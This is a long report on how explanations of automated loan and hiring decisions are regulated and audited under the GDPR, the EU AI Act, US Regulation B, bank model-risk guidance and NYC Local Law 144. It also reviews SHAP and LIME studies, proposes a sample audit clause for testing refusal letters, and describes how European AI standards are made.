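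An applicant might still struggle to use the right today. Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems in use before the relevant date in Chapter III, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86. A lender that put its model into service in 2026 and never changed the design might then never owe an explanation under the Act, unless it had built the system for public authorities, which have until 2 August 2030 to comply. It is unclear whether retraining the same model every quarter would count as a significant design change. For a fully automated refusal in the EU, the GDPR is the safer criterion until a court settles these points.

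### Documents for deployers and regulators

Articles 13 and 14 and Annex IV determine what the provider tells the deployer and what the provider must be able to show the authorities, but they give the applicant nothing directly.

*Article 13*, as presented on the European Commission's page, requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system produces no explanations could probably omit this description, but would still have the general duty of transparency.

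Under Article 14, the system must enable its overseers to interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. An auditor can use real cases to test whether overseers interpret the output correctly. For example, the auditor could show loan officers a SHAP chart for an applicant with average debt, on which debt has a contribution of zero. An officer who concludes that the model ignores debt has misread the chart.

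Annex IV specifies the technical documentation. As Mahale quotes it, point 2(b) requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. The 2026 amendment did not change this wording, but it lets small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies supply the information on a simplified form.

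For the lender, the "general logic" is the points formula. It is harder to say what the phrase requires for a neural network. Mahale considers circuit discovery an obvious source of this documentation. But a provider could reasonably claim to have met point 2(b) by describing the inputs, the type of network and its training objective, without explaining how the network reaches any particular decision. European standards will have to specify how much detail is enough.

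No outside body has to approve the lender's documentation in advance. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently require assessment by an independent body, and providers of the others assess their own systems. A national authority can later demand the documentation and any logs under the provider's control. The provider has to keep the documentation for ten years but the logs for only six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An auditor who arrives a year after the refusal may therefore find no record of the applicant's score.

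Under the new Article 4a of the amended Act, providers and deployers may exceptionally process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. The lender could use this exception to check whether the listed districts are a proxy for an ethnic group. But one condition is that no other party has access to the data. An external auditor would apparently have to write the test, let the lender run it, and find a way to verify the result without seeing the records.

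### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give applicants who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. The lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either state the reasons or explain how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. Federal agencies enforce these rules, and applicants can also sue.

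The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons it reports. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. If the scoring system adds up separate points for each factor, this is the same calculation as SHAP with the chosen comparison group as the baseline.

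Suppose the applicants who only just passed earn £32,000 and owe £13,000 on average, and half of them live in listed districts. The refused applicant's points compare as follows:

| Comparison group | Income | Debt | Postcode | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −5 | −2 | −12 | Postcode |
| Applicants who only just passed | −2 | +1 | −7.5 | Postcode |
| Applicants from listed districts | +2 | −3 | 0 | Debt |

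The commentary names the first two groups. The third is the baseline that hid the postcode in the earlier SHAP example, and using it would let the lender cite debt as the reason, as its letter did. But the commentary accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, so the lender could not use the third group. US credit law therefore partly settles the choice of baseline, which SHAP leaves to the analyst.

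This works less well for a model in which the effect of one input depends on the others, because no factor has points of its own. The lender has to estimate its reasons, often with feature attributions, which can change with the method or the sample. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. The bureau acknowledged that some lenders use post-hoc explanations, but required them to be able to validate these approximations, and warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to pick the closest reason from its sample form if that was not the real one. The sample form includes "excessive obligations in relation to income", which is very close to what the lender wrote.

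The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and an auditor should not assume that either circular still represents its position. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would still apply if a circular were withdrawn. But an auditor could no longer rely on the bureau's explicit statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations, and would have to argue for such checks from the accuracy requirement.

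A US notice can reveal less than the GDPR requires, because the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Place of residence" could therefore be an adequate reason, even though the applicant would learn nothing from it about the list or the 15 points.

### Bank guidance without a duty to applicants

US bank regulators also expect banks to manage the risk that their models are wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators as letter SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It gives refused applicants no rights. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

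The guidance recommends checking a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense. For some models, it suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than examining the model's underlying theory. It also recommends comparing the model's predictions with later outcomes and monitoring the model in use. Internal auditors would generally assess whether this work was rigorous and effective rather than repeat it.

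A global explanation could show the people who validate the lender's model how much it relies on the list of districts. They could then test the list against past loans. But the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so if the districts predict defaults well, the model could pass these checks even though the letters to applicants give the wrong reason.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that replaced its scoring formula with a language model would have to decide for itself which controls to use. The regulators plan to request information about such models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

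### New York City's comparison of selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144 instead relies on yearly bias audits of hiring and promotion tools. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, as N'dure explains in *NYC Local Law 144*. The law does not give rejected candidates a right to an explanation of the decision.

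The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the rate of the group with the highest rate to get an impact ratio. If the two groups in the earlier loan example were job applicants, with success rates of 62% and 77%, the lower group's ratio would be 0.62/0.77, or about 0.81. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in employment cases, and this ratio is just above that threshold. Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio.

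A company cannot change the result of this test by choosing a convenient explanation method. But the test would not show that the postcode deduction caused the whole gap. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who collected 44 audit reports published under the law, note that even some of the auditors have argued that the audits are not holistic evaluations.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team found 17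 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one.

The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is a weakness in the law's design as well as its enforcement, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law or doesn't use such a tool. Timko and Schmidt also list inconsistent handling of complaints and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

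### The refused loan under each rule

The lender would have to write something different under each of these rules. Local Law 144 does not cover loans, so its entry treats the model as a hiring tool.

| Rule | What the lender could write | Evidence to support it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | "We used your income, debts and postcode. You scored 53 and needed 60. We deducted 15 points because your district is on our list of areas with many defaults." | Logged inputs and score; the same application with an unlisted postcode, which scores 68 |
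| AI Act, Article 86 | "Our model recommended refusal, and an employee followed its score. Your district and income lowered the score most." | Logs and staff overrides; decisions on cases where the score and the ceiling disagree |
| AI Act, Annex IV | "The model adds points for income and deducts points for debt and for living in a listed district." | Source code, training records and a sample of resubmitted applications |
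| Regulation B | "Place of residence; income" | Points lost against one of the two permitted comparison groups |
| US bank guidance | "Borrowers in listed districts default more often than others with the same income and debt." | Past loans, including some the model did not learn from |
| Local Law 144 | "The selection rates were 62% and 77%, and the impact ratio was 0.81." | Decisions counted by group |

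The GDPR and Regulation B both require the real cause of a decision, so the letter about the 35% ceiling breaches both. A letter that mentioned the model but still gave the ceiling as the reason would be more likely to comply with Article 86, at least until a court rules on how accurate the "main elements" must be. Annex IV and the bank guidance are even less strict, because neither requires anyone to compare the letters with the decisions. The lender could describe its model correctly to regulators and still send every applicant the wrong reason.

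Even where the law requires the real cause, a plausible but false explanation can go unchallenged because the applicant may never suspect that it is wrong. An auditor checking compliance with the GDPR or Regulation B should therefore take a sample of decision letters, change the factor given as the reason in each, and resubmit the applications.

An accurate letter does not make the decision lawful. If the lender told the applicant about the 15-point deduction, it would meet its duty to explain, but it would also give the applicant the first piece of evidence for a discrimination claim. A court deciding that claim would need to know who lives in the listed districts and whether the lender had a good enough reason for the deduction.

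## Writing an explainability test into an audit standard

Regulation B requires a lender to give the real reasons for a refusal, but it does not specify how an auditor should check them. An audit standard could supply a test that any competent auditor would run the same way. The closest existing document is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, usually cited as TS 6254, which ISO/IEC published in final form in September 2025. The distinction between a rationale and a justification comes from its draft.

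TS 6254 is mainly a catalogue, which sorts explainability methods into five groups:

- empirical analysis, such as studying a system's errors or removing a part to see what changes
- post hoc methods, both local and global
- inherently interpretable components, which people can understand directly
- architecture- and task-driven methods, which design the system to produce something explanatory, such as a written rationale
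- data explanation

The specification also discusses explainability at each stage of a system's life, from inception to retirement. It describes auditors' objectives, but that entry shares a page with entries for seven other stakeholder groups, so it has little room for a procedure. About two pages cover evaluating a system's explanations. The stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on where they apply. None of the headings refers to a threshold or an acceptance test, so a lender could apparently follow the specification and still send applicants the wrong reasons.

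An informative annex, which in ISO documents sets no requirements, covers concerns and limitations. In the March 2025 ISO/IEC draft, its topics included confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. These warnings are useful to auditors. For example, someone who sees an attribution of zero for income and concludes that the model ignores income is over-interpreting the attribution.

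The definition of explainability also leaves the audience for an audit standard to specify. Under TS 6254, a system is explainable if it enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. Two auditors could disagree about the same system if one has applicants in mind and the other has engineers.

### How explanation tools performed on credit models

A standard should not demand more than the available tools can deliver. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) report how well explainability tools handle three tasks that US regulation gives lenders: stating reasons for refusals, checking for discrimination and managing model risk. The team, from Stanford and the US non-profit research organisation FinRegLab, built credit models from US credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017. The simplest was a logistic regression, which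 turns a weighted sum of a few inputs into a probability. The most complex were an XGBoost model and a neural network, each with hundreds of inputs.

For the task on refusals, each tool had to name the four features that counted most against each of 3,000 refused applicants. US refusal notices typically give up to four reasons. Five companies submitted answers, and the researchers added four versions of open-source tools. All the tools used some form of SHAP or LIME.

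Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the team used two indirect tests. In the nearest neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with very similar values on the four named features. If the model approved that person, something other than the four features must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and checked whether the model now approved the application. For comparison, they also ran both tests on randomly chosen features.

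| Four features chosen by | Complex models: similar applicants approved | Complex models: approved after the change | Logistic regression: similar applicants approved | Logistic regression: approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions towards refusal | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Chance | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good tool has a low figure for similar applicants and a high one for approvals after the change. On the complex models, SHAP did far better than LIME, which did little better than chance. On the logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP in the perturbation test.

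The results also depended on how the tools used SHAP. Some ranked features by the size of their contribution, whether it counted for or against the applicant, which can list a feature that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With this ranking, the complex models approved 15% to 24% of the similar applicants, compared with 3% to 6% when the tools considered only contributions towards refusal.

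The nearest neighbour test is weaker for an auditor than the perturbation test, because people who match on four features usually match on related ones too. If most applicants with high debts lived in listed districts, a tool that wrongly blamed debt for a refusal could pass, because the neighbours would lose the same 15 points for their postcodes. The perturbation test changes only the named features. The team also ran it on the features most closely correlated with the named ones. Changing the features named by the better SHAP tools always lowered the predicted risk more than changing their close correlates did, but this was true of LIME's features in only 56% of comparisons.

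Even good tools often gave different reasons for the same applicant. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools agreed on 1.8 of the four features on average, and two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. Grouping the features into 14 broader kinds, such as "loan balance", raised the agreement between the SHAP tools to about 2.3. An audit standard that required two auditors to find the same four features could therefore fail a lender whose explanations were sound.

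Some tools also identified features related to gaps between racial or ethnic groups, but an auditor who finds the cause of a gap may still not know how to reduce it. Removing the few features that companies had picked out did not make the models significantly fairer, and it made their predictions significantly worse. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better.

The figures show how the tools compare with each other and with chance, but they are not error rates, because the true reasons were unknown. The data provider also required the team to hide some feature names, so nobody tested the final step, where the mistake in the loan example occurred. In that step, a lender turns features into the sentences that applicants read.

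Auditors can also study lending decisions without testing any explanation tool. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines about 80,000 personal loans from a US financial technology platform this way.

### Whether people find flaws with the tools

An accurate explanation helps an audit only if the auditor notices what is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in their original paper on LIME. They deliberately trained a poor image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

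This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the same pictures twice without explanations. The flaw was also easy to see once the explanations highlighted the snow. An auditor would notice just as easily if postcode came first in a list of reasons. It would be harder to spot that postcode was a proxy for ethnicity, because the list doesn't show which ethnic groups live in which districts.

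Some practising auditors have doubts about the tools. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build such tools. SHAP was the most popular tool on GitHub for analysing a model's performance. But an interviewee at a technology start-up was "still not convinced of the validity" of some commonly used methods, and a government auditor pointed out that altering inputs can produce combinations that no real person would have.

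Of the 33 explainability tools in Ojewale and colleagues' catalogue, 42% were proprietary, compared with 22% of all the tools. A proprietary tool makes it harder for a second auditor to find out why two results differ. Their search ended in September 2023, so the proportions may have changed. They also found only two tools for communicating an audit's results.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

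Auditors rarely have time to study every part of a complex model. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) use a mathematical model to work out what a regulator should look at when it can see only a simplified explanation of a lender's predictions. The lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator also cares about other things, such as the gap between two groups' average scores.

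The explanation is a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few chosen inputs, with one weight for each input. The regulator chooses the inputs and sets the weights that the explanation must show. The lender may then use any model, however complicated, whose explanation has those weights. The resulting model combines the regulator's preferred weights on the chosen inputs with everything in the lender's preferred model that the explanation does not capture.

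The regulator could instead ban complicated models and require a linear formula that uses only the chosen inputs. It does better by allowing the complicated model if

min E[ (L − R − b·s)² ] < min E[ (R − b·s)² ]

where L is the lender's preferred score, R is the regulator's preferred score, s is the list of chosen inputs (including a constant) and b is their weights. Each side takes the weights that make the average squared error smallest. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the explanation misses. The right side is what the regulator loses by limiting the model to those inputs. A complicated model is therefore acceptable when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the whole model.

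Suppose the regulator objects only to the loan formula's 15-point deduction for living in a listed district. An explanation that covers only this input captures the whole disagreement, so the left side is zero. A model limited to any single input would lose useful information about income, debt or both, so the right side is above zero. The regulator should let the lender keep income and debt in the formula and check the weight on listed districts.

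The same example shows why an explanation aimed at the suspected harm can be more useful than a general one. If the three inputs are independent, and the standard deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, then income accounts for 66% of the variation in scores, the postcode deduction for 24% and debt for 11%. If the explanation can include only one input, a general tool selects income because it describes the model best. But the regulator has no complaint about income, so that explanation is useless to it. It would be better to include the input that best predicts the disagreement. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess prove that when the concern is equal treatment of groups, the inputs to include are those that best predict which group a person belongs to.

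The test used about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables. The complicated models were built from decision trees, and the explanations covered five variables. A lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The first gap in the table is the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants, and the second is the difference in their average predicted chance of repayment.

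| Lender's model | Gap in approvals | Gap in predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated, no restriction | 4.5 points | 10.1 points | 0.093 |
| Five-variable linear formula | 1.8 points | 6.2 points | 0.110 |
| Complicated, with a general explanation | 0.9 points | 4.6 points | 0.103 |
| Complicated, with a targeted explanation | 0.04 points | 4.0 points | 0.103 |

The complicated models with either kind of explanation had smaller gaps and smaller errors than the simple formula. Most of the improvement came from having any explanation to check. Targeting almost eliminated the gap in approvals, but that result depends on the 85% cut-off, and the gap in predictions fell only from 4.6 to 4.0 points. In a second experiment, where the regulator worried about losses in a recession, the two kinds of explanation gave nearly the same result.

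The theory assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does, and knows exactly which weights it wants. It also assumes that the lender is pursuing accuracy and not trying to evade the check. A lender trying to evade it could deduct 15 points from half the people in listed districts and add 15 points for the other half. The average weight on listed districts would then be zero, even though the postcode would still decide many applications. The main lesson for an audit standard is to name the suspected harm before choosing the explanation. An auditor should then test important subgroups separately.

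### Requiring a named method

A standard could require every lender to use a particular method, such as SHAP. The best argument for this is consistency. Every lender would make the same calculation, auditors could compare lenders, and a small lender would know exactly what to buy. Many of the people Ojewale's team interviewed wanted more standardised ways to evaluate systems. US credit law already restricts the choice of method somewhat by limiting the comparison groups a lender may use.

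However, requiring a method by name does little to ensure good explanations. The tools in the FinRegLab study that ranked SHAP contributions by size would have satisfied a rule to "use SHAP", although they did much worse than the others. A named method can also become outdated. The Partnership on AI's *Making It Easier to Compare the Tools for Explainable AI* counted more than 150 tools published between 2015 and 2021, and warned that choosing one could become a box-checking exercise. The non-profit proposed a one-page sheet that describes each tool under 22 headings, including its licence, the models it supports and the algorithms it offers. The sheet would help a lender choose a tool, but it has no heading for how faithful the tool's explanations have proved in tests.

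The refused applicant's letter could also pass an audit under such a rule, because SHAP attributes the refusal to debt if the lender uses only people from listed districts as the baseline.

### Requiring a measured property

A standard could require explanations to achieve a measured result rather than prescribe a method. Lenders could then use any method, including new ones, and the auditor would check the explanation itself. The FinRegLab study shows that such measurements are possible even when the true reasons are unknown, because an auditor can compare the named features with random or closely correlated ones.

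The choice of property to test matters. Reproducibility is easy to measure, but a false explanation can be reproducible. Anyone who applies the lender's policy manual to debts at 40% of income will get the same false reason that its letter gave. Mahale's filing criterion is more demanding because it measures agreement across all the settings an analyst could defend, but analysts can still agree on a wrong answer.

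Faithfulness is closer to what an auditor needs to know. But established measures of faithfulness can contradict each other, so a standard that only required "faithful" explanations would let each lender choose whichever measure suited it. The standard therefore has to describe the test in full. A lender that knows the test can still tune its explanations to pass, so the auditor should choose the cases only after the lender has sent the letters.

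### Requiring a readable model

The third approach is to require inherently interpretable models, which people can read directly, such as a points formula or a short decision tree.

An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, so there is no approximation to get wrong. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024) proposes that policymakers set "no-go" zones where companies could not rely on post hoc explanations, depending on the use and its likely impact. It quotes the researchers Rudin and Radin, who argued in 2019 that nobody should use a black-box model for an important decision unless no interpretable model is equally accurate. On this view, the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often just an assumption.

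All three authors hold senior positions at PolyML, and the paper presents the company's own technique for explainable models as an example. The technique selects the most important inputs before anyone builds the model. Witzel and colleagues argue that this makes the model fully interpretable, whatever algorithm it uses. This is unconvincing, because an auditor who knows that a model uses income, debt and postcode does not necessarily know how it combines them, or that a listed district lowers the score by 15 points.

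Blattner, Nelson and Spiess present the strongest objection to requiring readable models. Their simple formula was less accurate and had wider gaps between groups than the complicated models they checked with explanations, but they limited it to five of the 518 variables. A longer scorecard or a small set of rules might have done much better while remaining readable, so their results are good evidence against requiring very simple models but not against requiring readable ones. The FinRegLab study does not settle the question either, because it tested only explanations made after training.

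A readable model also does not guarantee that the letters give the right reasons. The loan formula is as readable as a model can be, and the lender still gave the wrong reason because the employee who wrote the letter never looked at the formula. A readable model makes an audit cheaper, and a standard could require less testing for one, but it should still require the auditor to compare the letters with the model.

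### A sample clause for the loan model

A measured test of faithfulness is therefore the best basis for the requirement, as long as the standard also fixes the settings. In Ojewale's study, an interviewee who worked at a large technology company suggested writing rules in three tiers: a plain legal minimum, a precise technical route to meeting it, and best practice for companies that can do more. In the clause below, the claim is the plain minimum and the other entries are the technical route.

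| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the model alone decides to refuse a loan, the first reason in the letter is the input that counted most against the applicant. |
| Baseline | Each auditor draws 5,000 people at random from everyone who applied that quarter, and keeps the list. |
| Settings | The auditor uses the version of the model that made the decision and confirms that it reproduces the logged score. The auditor then replaces one input with the value of each person on the baseline list in turn, holds the other inputs fixed, and records the average rise in the score. The auditor repeats this for every input. |
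| Sample | After the quarter ends, the auditors draw 473 refusal letters at random. |
| Error tolerance | A letter fails if another input produces a rise more than 1 point larger than the named input does. The lender passes if no more than one letter fails. |
| Agreement | Two auditors test the same letters separately, with their own code and their own baseline lists. Their average rises must match to within 1 point, and they must reach the same result. Otherwise they report no result until they have found the cause. |
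| Stated limits | The report states which model version and dates it covers. It states that the test does not show whether the reason is lawful, whether the model is fair or whether an input is a proxy. The result lapses when the lender changes the model. |

The lender can use any method to choose its reasons, because the auditors test only whether the reasons are right. If at most one of 473 sampled letters fails, the auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the letters give the wrong main reason. The test is strict, since a lender with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only about 32% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass about 92% of the time. A regulator that considered this too harsh could require a larger sample and allow more failures.

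Each auditor needs about 7 million queries, because the test uses 5,000 baseline values for each of three inputs in 473 letters. A computer can easily do this for a points formula. For a large model with hundreds of inputs, the standard would need a shorter baseline list or tests of fewer inputs. The auditors also need to see the score, because the decision alone would not show how much each input counted.

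Separate baseline lists guard against the kind of instability that Hwang and colleagues found in SHAP, where a different background sample could change the leading reason. With 5,000 people on each list, the two auditors' averages would rarely differ by more than about half a point. A larger difference would suggest that someone's code had a mistake or that the lender had given the auditors access to different models.

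Replacing one input at a time measures each input's effect exactly in the points formula, but it can fail for other models. Suppose a model deducts 15 points from anyone who lives in a listed district or rents their home, and an applicant does both. Replacing either input alone doesn't change the score, so neither would appear to matter. For a model like this, the standard should also require the auditors to replace inputs in pairs.

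The clause would also need a different claim for each suspected harm. To test for dependence on postcodes, the claim could be that moving an applicant between a listed and an unlisted district changes fewer than 1% of decisions. The loan formula would fail this test, because giving everyone an unlisted postcode in the earlier example with two ethnic groups changed 210 of the 2,000 decisions, or 10.5%.

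### A failed audit and a passed one

Suppose the average person on each baseline list earns £35,000 and owes £10,000, and that one in five lives in a listed district. The table shows the average rise in the score when the auditor replaces each input.

| Applicant | Reason in the letter | Income | Debt | Postcode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns £30,000, owes £12,000, listed district | Debt | +5 | +2 | +12 | Fail |
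| The same applicant, with a corrected letter | Postcode | +5 | +2 | +12 | Pass |
| Earns £33,000, owes £30,000, unlisted district | Debt | +2 | +20 | −3 | Pass |

The original letter fails because the postcode counted for 10 points more than the debts did. The third applicant also scored 53, but debt was the main reason. The lender's standard wording is true for some applicants and false for others, so the auditors have to test a sample of letters and cannot just review the template.

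In the first audit, the employees who write the letters still work from the policy manual. Both auditors find 180 failed letters out of 473, and the lender fails. It then changes its software so that each letter takes its main reason from the applicant's score. In the next quarter, both auditors find one failed letter, into which an employee had pasted the old wording, and the lender passes. The auditors can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of that quarter's letters gave the wrong main reason, but this result does not establish that the lender was entitled to deduct points for the postcode.

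## How audit standards are made and who could make them

The sample clause for the loan model would not bind anyone until an organisation with some authority adopted it. In the EU, the most direct route is a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission requests to support an EU law. A company that follows one can gain a legal presumption that it complies with that law. Elsewhere, audit standards get their force from regulators, professional bodies, contracts or the companies' own promises.

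### From a request to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards, as EU product laws have done since 1985. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to go the whole way for the AI Act:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, stating which legal requirements the standards should cover. It sent the first AI request in 2023, before the Act became law, and replaced it in 2025.
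2. A technical committee writes the draft. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three organisations that the EU recognises for this work, had set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft or vote.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry. The national bodies collect comments, and the committee revises the text. The draft of EN 18286 reached this stage in October 2025.
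4. The national bodies vote. According to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), voting on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026. The members come from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, and they all have to adopt an approved standard nationally without altering it.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. They announced this step in July 2026, in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).
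6. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts a provider's compliance then has to disprove it. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can respond by keeping, restricting or withdrawing the citation.

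Because of this shift, a weak explainability test could be worse than none. If a cited standard required only that a lender's explanations be reproducible, the refused applicant's letter would pass despite being false. An authority challenging the lender under the AI Act would then start at a disadvantage.

The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. In its revised request, the European Commission describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, but CEN and CENELEC tie EN 18286 mainly to Article 17. Before relying on a standard, a provider should therefore read both its annex and the decision that cites it. Neither the request nor the standard concerns Article 86, which gives the applicant a right to an explanation.

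### The AI Act standards so far

| Standard | Subject | Use in an audit of the refused loan | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Find out who was responsible for the model and how the company corrects faults | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Check whether the lender considered discrimination through postcodes | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Recover the applicant's score and the model version | Draft |
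| prEN 18229-3 | Transparency and human oversight | Check whether loan officers can interpret the score | Draft |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft. When EN 18286 went out for enquiry, prEN 18228 was still a working draft, the stage before that.

The Commission's first request had set a deadline of April 2025, so even EN 18286 came out more than a year late. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the technical board of CEN and CENELEC took two decisions in autumn 2025 to help JTC 21 deliver. In October 2025 the two organisations also announced that delayed AI standards could skip the final vote if the enquiry had gone well, though EN 18286 still went through one. Skipping the vote saves months, but the national bodies lose their last chance to reject changes that the committee makes after the enquiry.

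European Parliament Research expects the AI Act to take full effect in 2028, now that the main high-risk duties have been postponed (*AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026).

EN 18286 will not help the refused applicant much. It covers quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. The October 2025 draft has clauses on staff competence, data, validation, documentation, monitoring after release and handling nonconformities, but none of its headings mentions explanations. An auditor applying it would probably ask whether the lender had a procedure for testing its model, without resubmitting any applications to it. If the lender is a bank, the Act also lets it meet most of its quality management duty through the governance rules that banks already follow.

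An explainability test would fit most naturally in prEN 18229-3, but that standard covers the duties in Articles 13 and 14, which concern the people who operate the system. The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, and the transparency area covers information for a system's users. A standard on whether applicants receive the real reason for a decision would need a new request from the Commission before it could give anyone a presumption of conformity.

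### Who writes the European standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how JTC 21 works. According to the Ombudsman's opening letter, the group's main concerns were that the committee's members, the interests they represent and its minutes are not public, and that big technology companies allegedly dominate the committee. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

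In its reply, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private activity based on consensus and said it had no power to interfere in technical content that complies with the law. It accepted that it must monitor the work in detail, a duty the Court of Justice had imposed in a 2016 case about building materials. Seven officials have registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

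However, the Commission had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing who the experts work for. It is hard to see how the Commission can judge whether big companies dominate without that information, and the campaigners' claim that they do is difficult to verify for the same reason.

The European Ombudsman's office closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the record published with the European Commission's reply. Two days later, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho nevertheless asked for the standards process to be more open, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

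Some groups outside industry take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. StandICT, a publicly funded EU initiative, helps with the cost of attending. It has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts for standards work, though not only on AI.

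Who sits on the committee would matter for a test like the sample clause. The clause's limit of one failed letter in 473 is partly a technical choice and partly a decision about how many applicants may receive a false reason. An expert employed by a lender might sincerely prefer a looser limit, or a test of whether explanations are consistent rather than true. Readers of the finished standard could not find out who had argued for the limit.

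### Certifying a company and testing a decision

ISO and IEC write international AI standards through a similar process, but without a request from the Commission. A national body proposes a project, a working group writes a draft, and the committee comments on it. For a full International Standard, the national bodies then vote on an enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. A technical specification, such as the catalogue of explainability methods in TS 6254, needs only a two-thirds vote inside the committee, so it is quicker to produce but has less authority.

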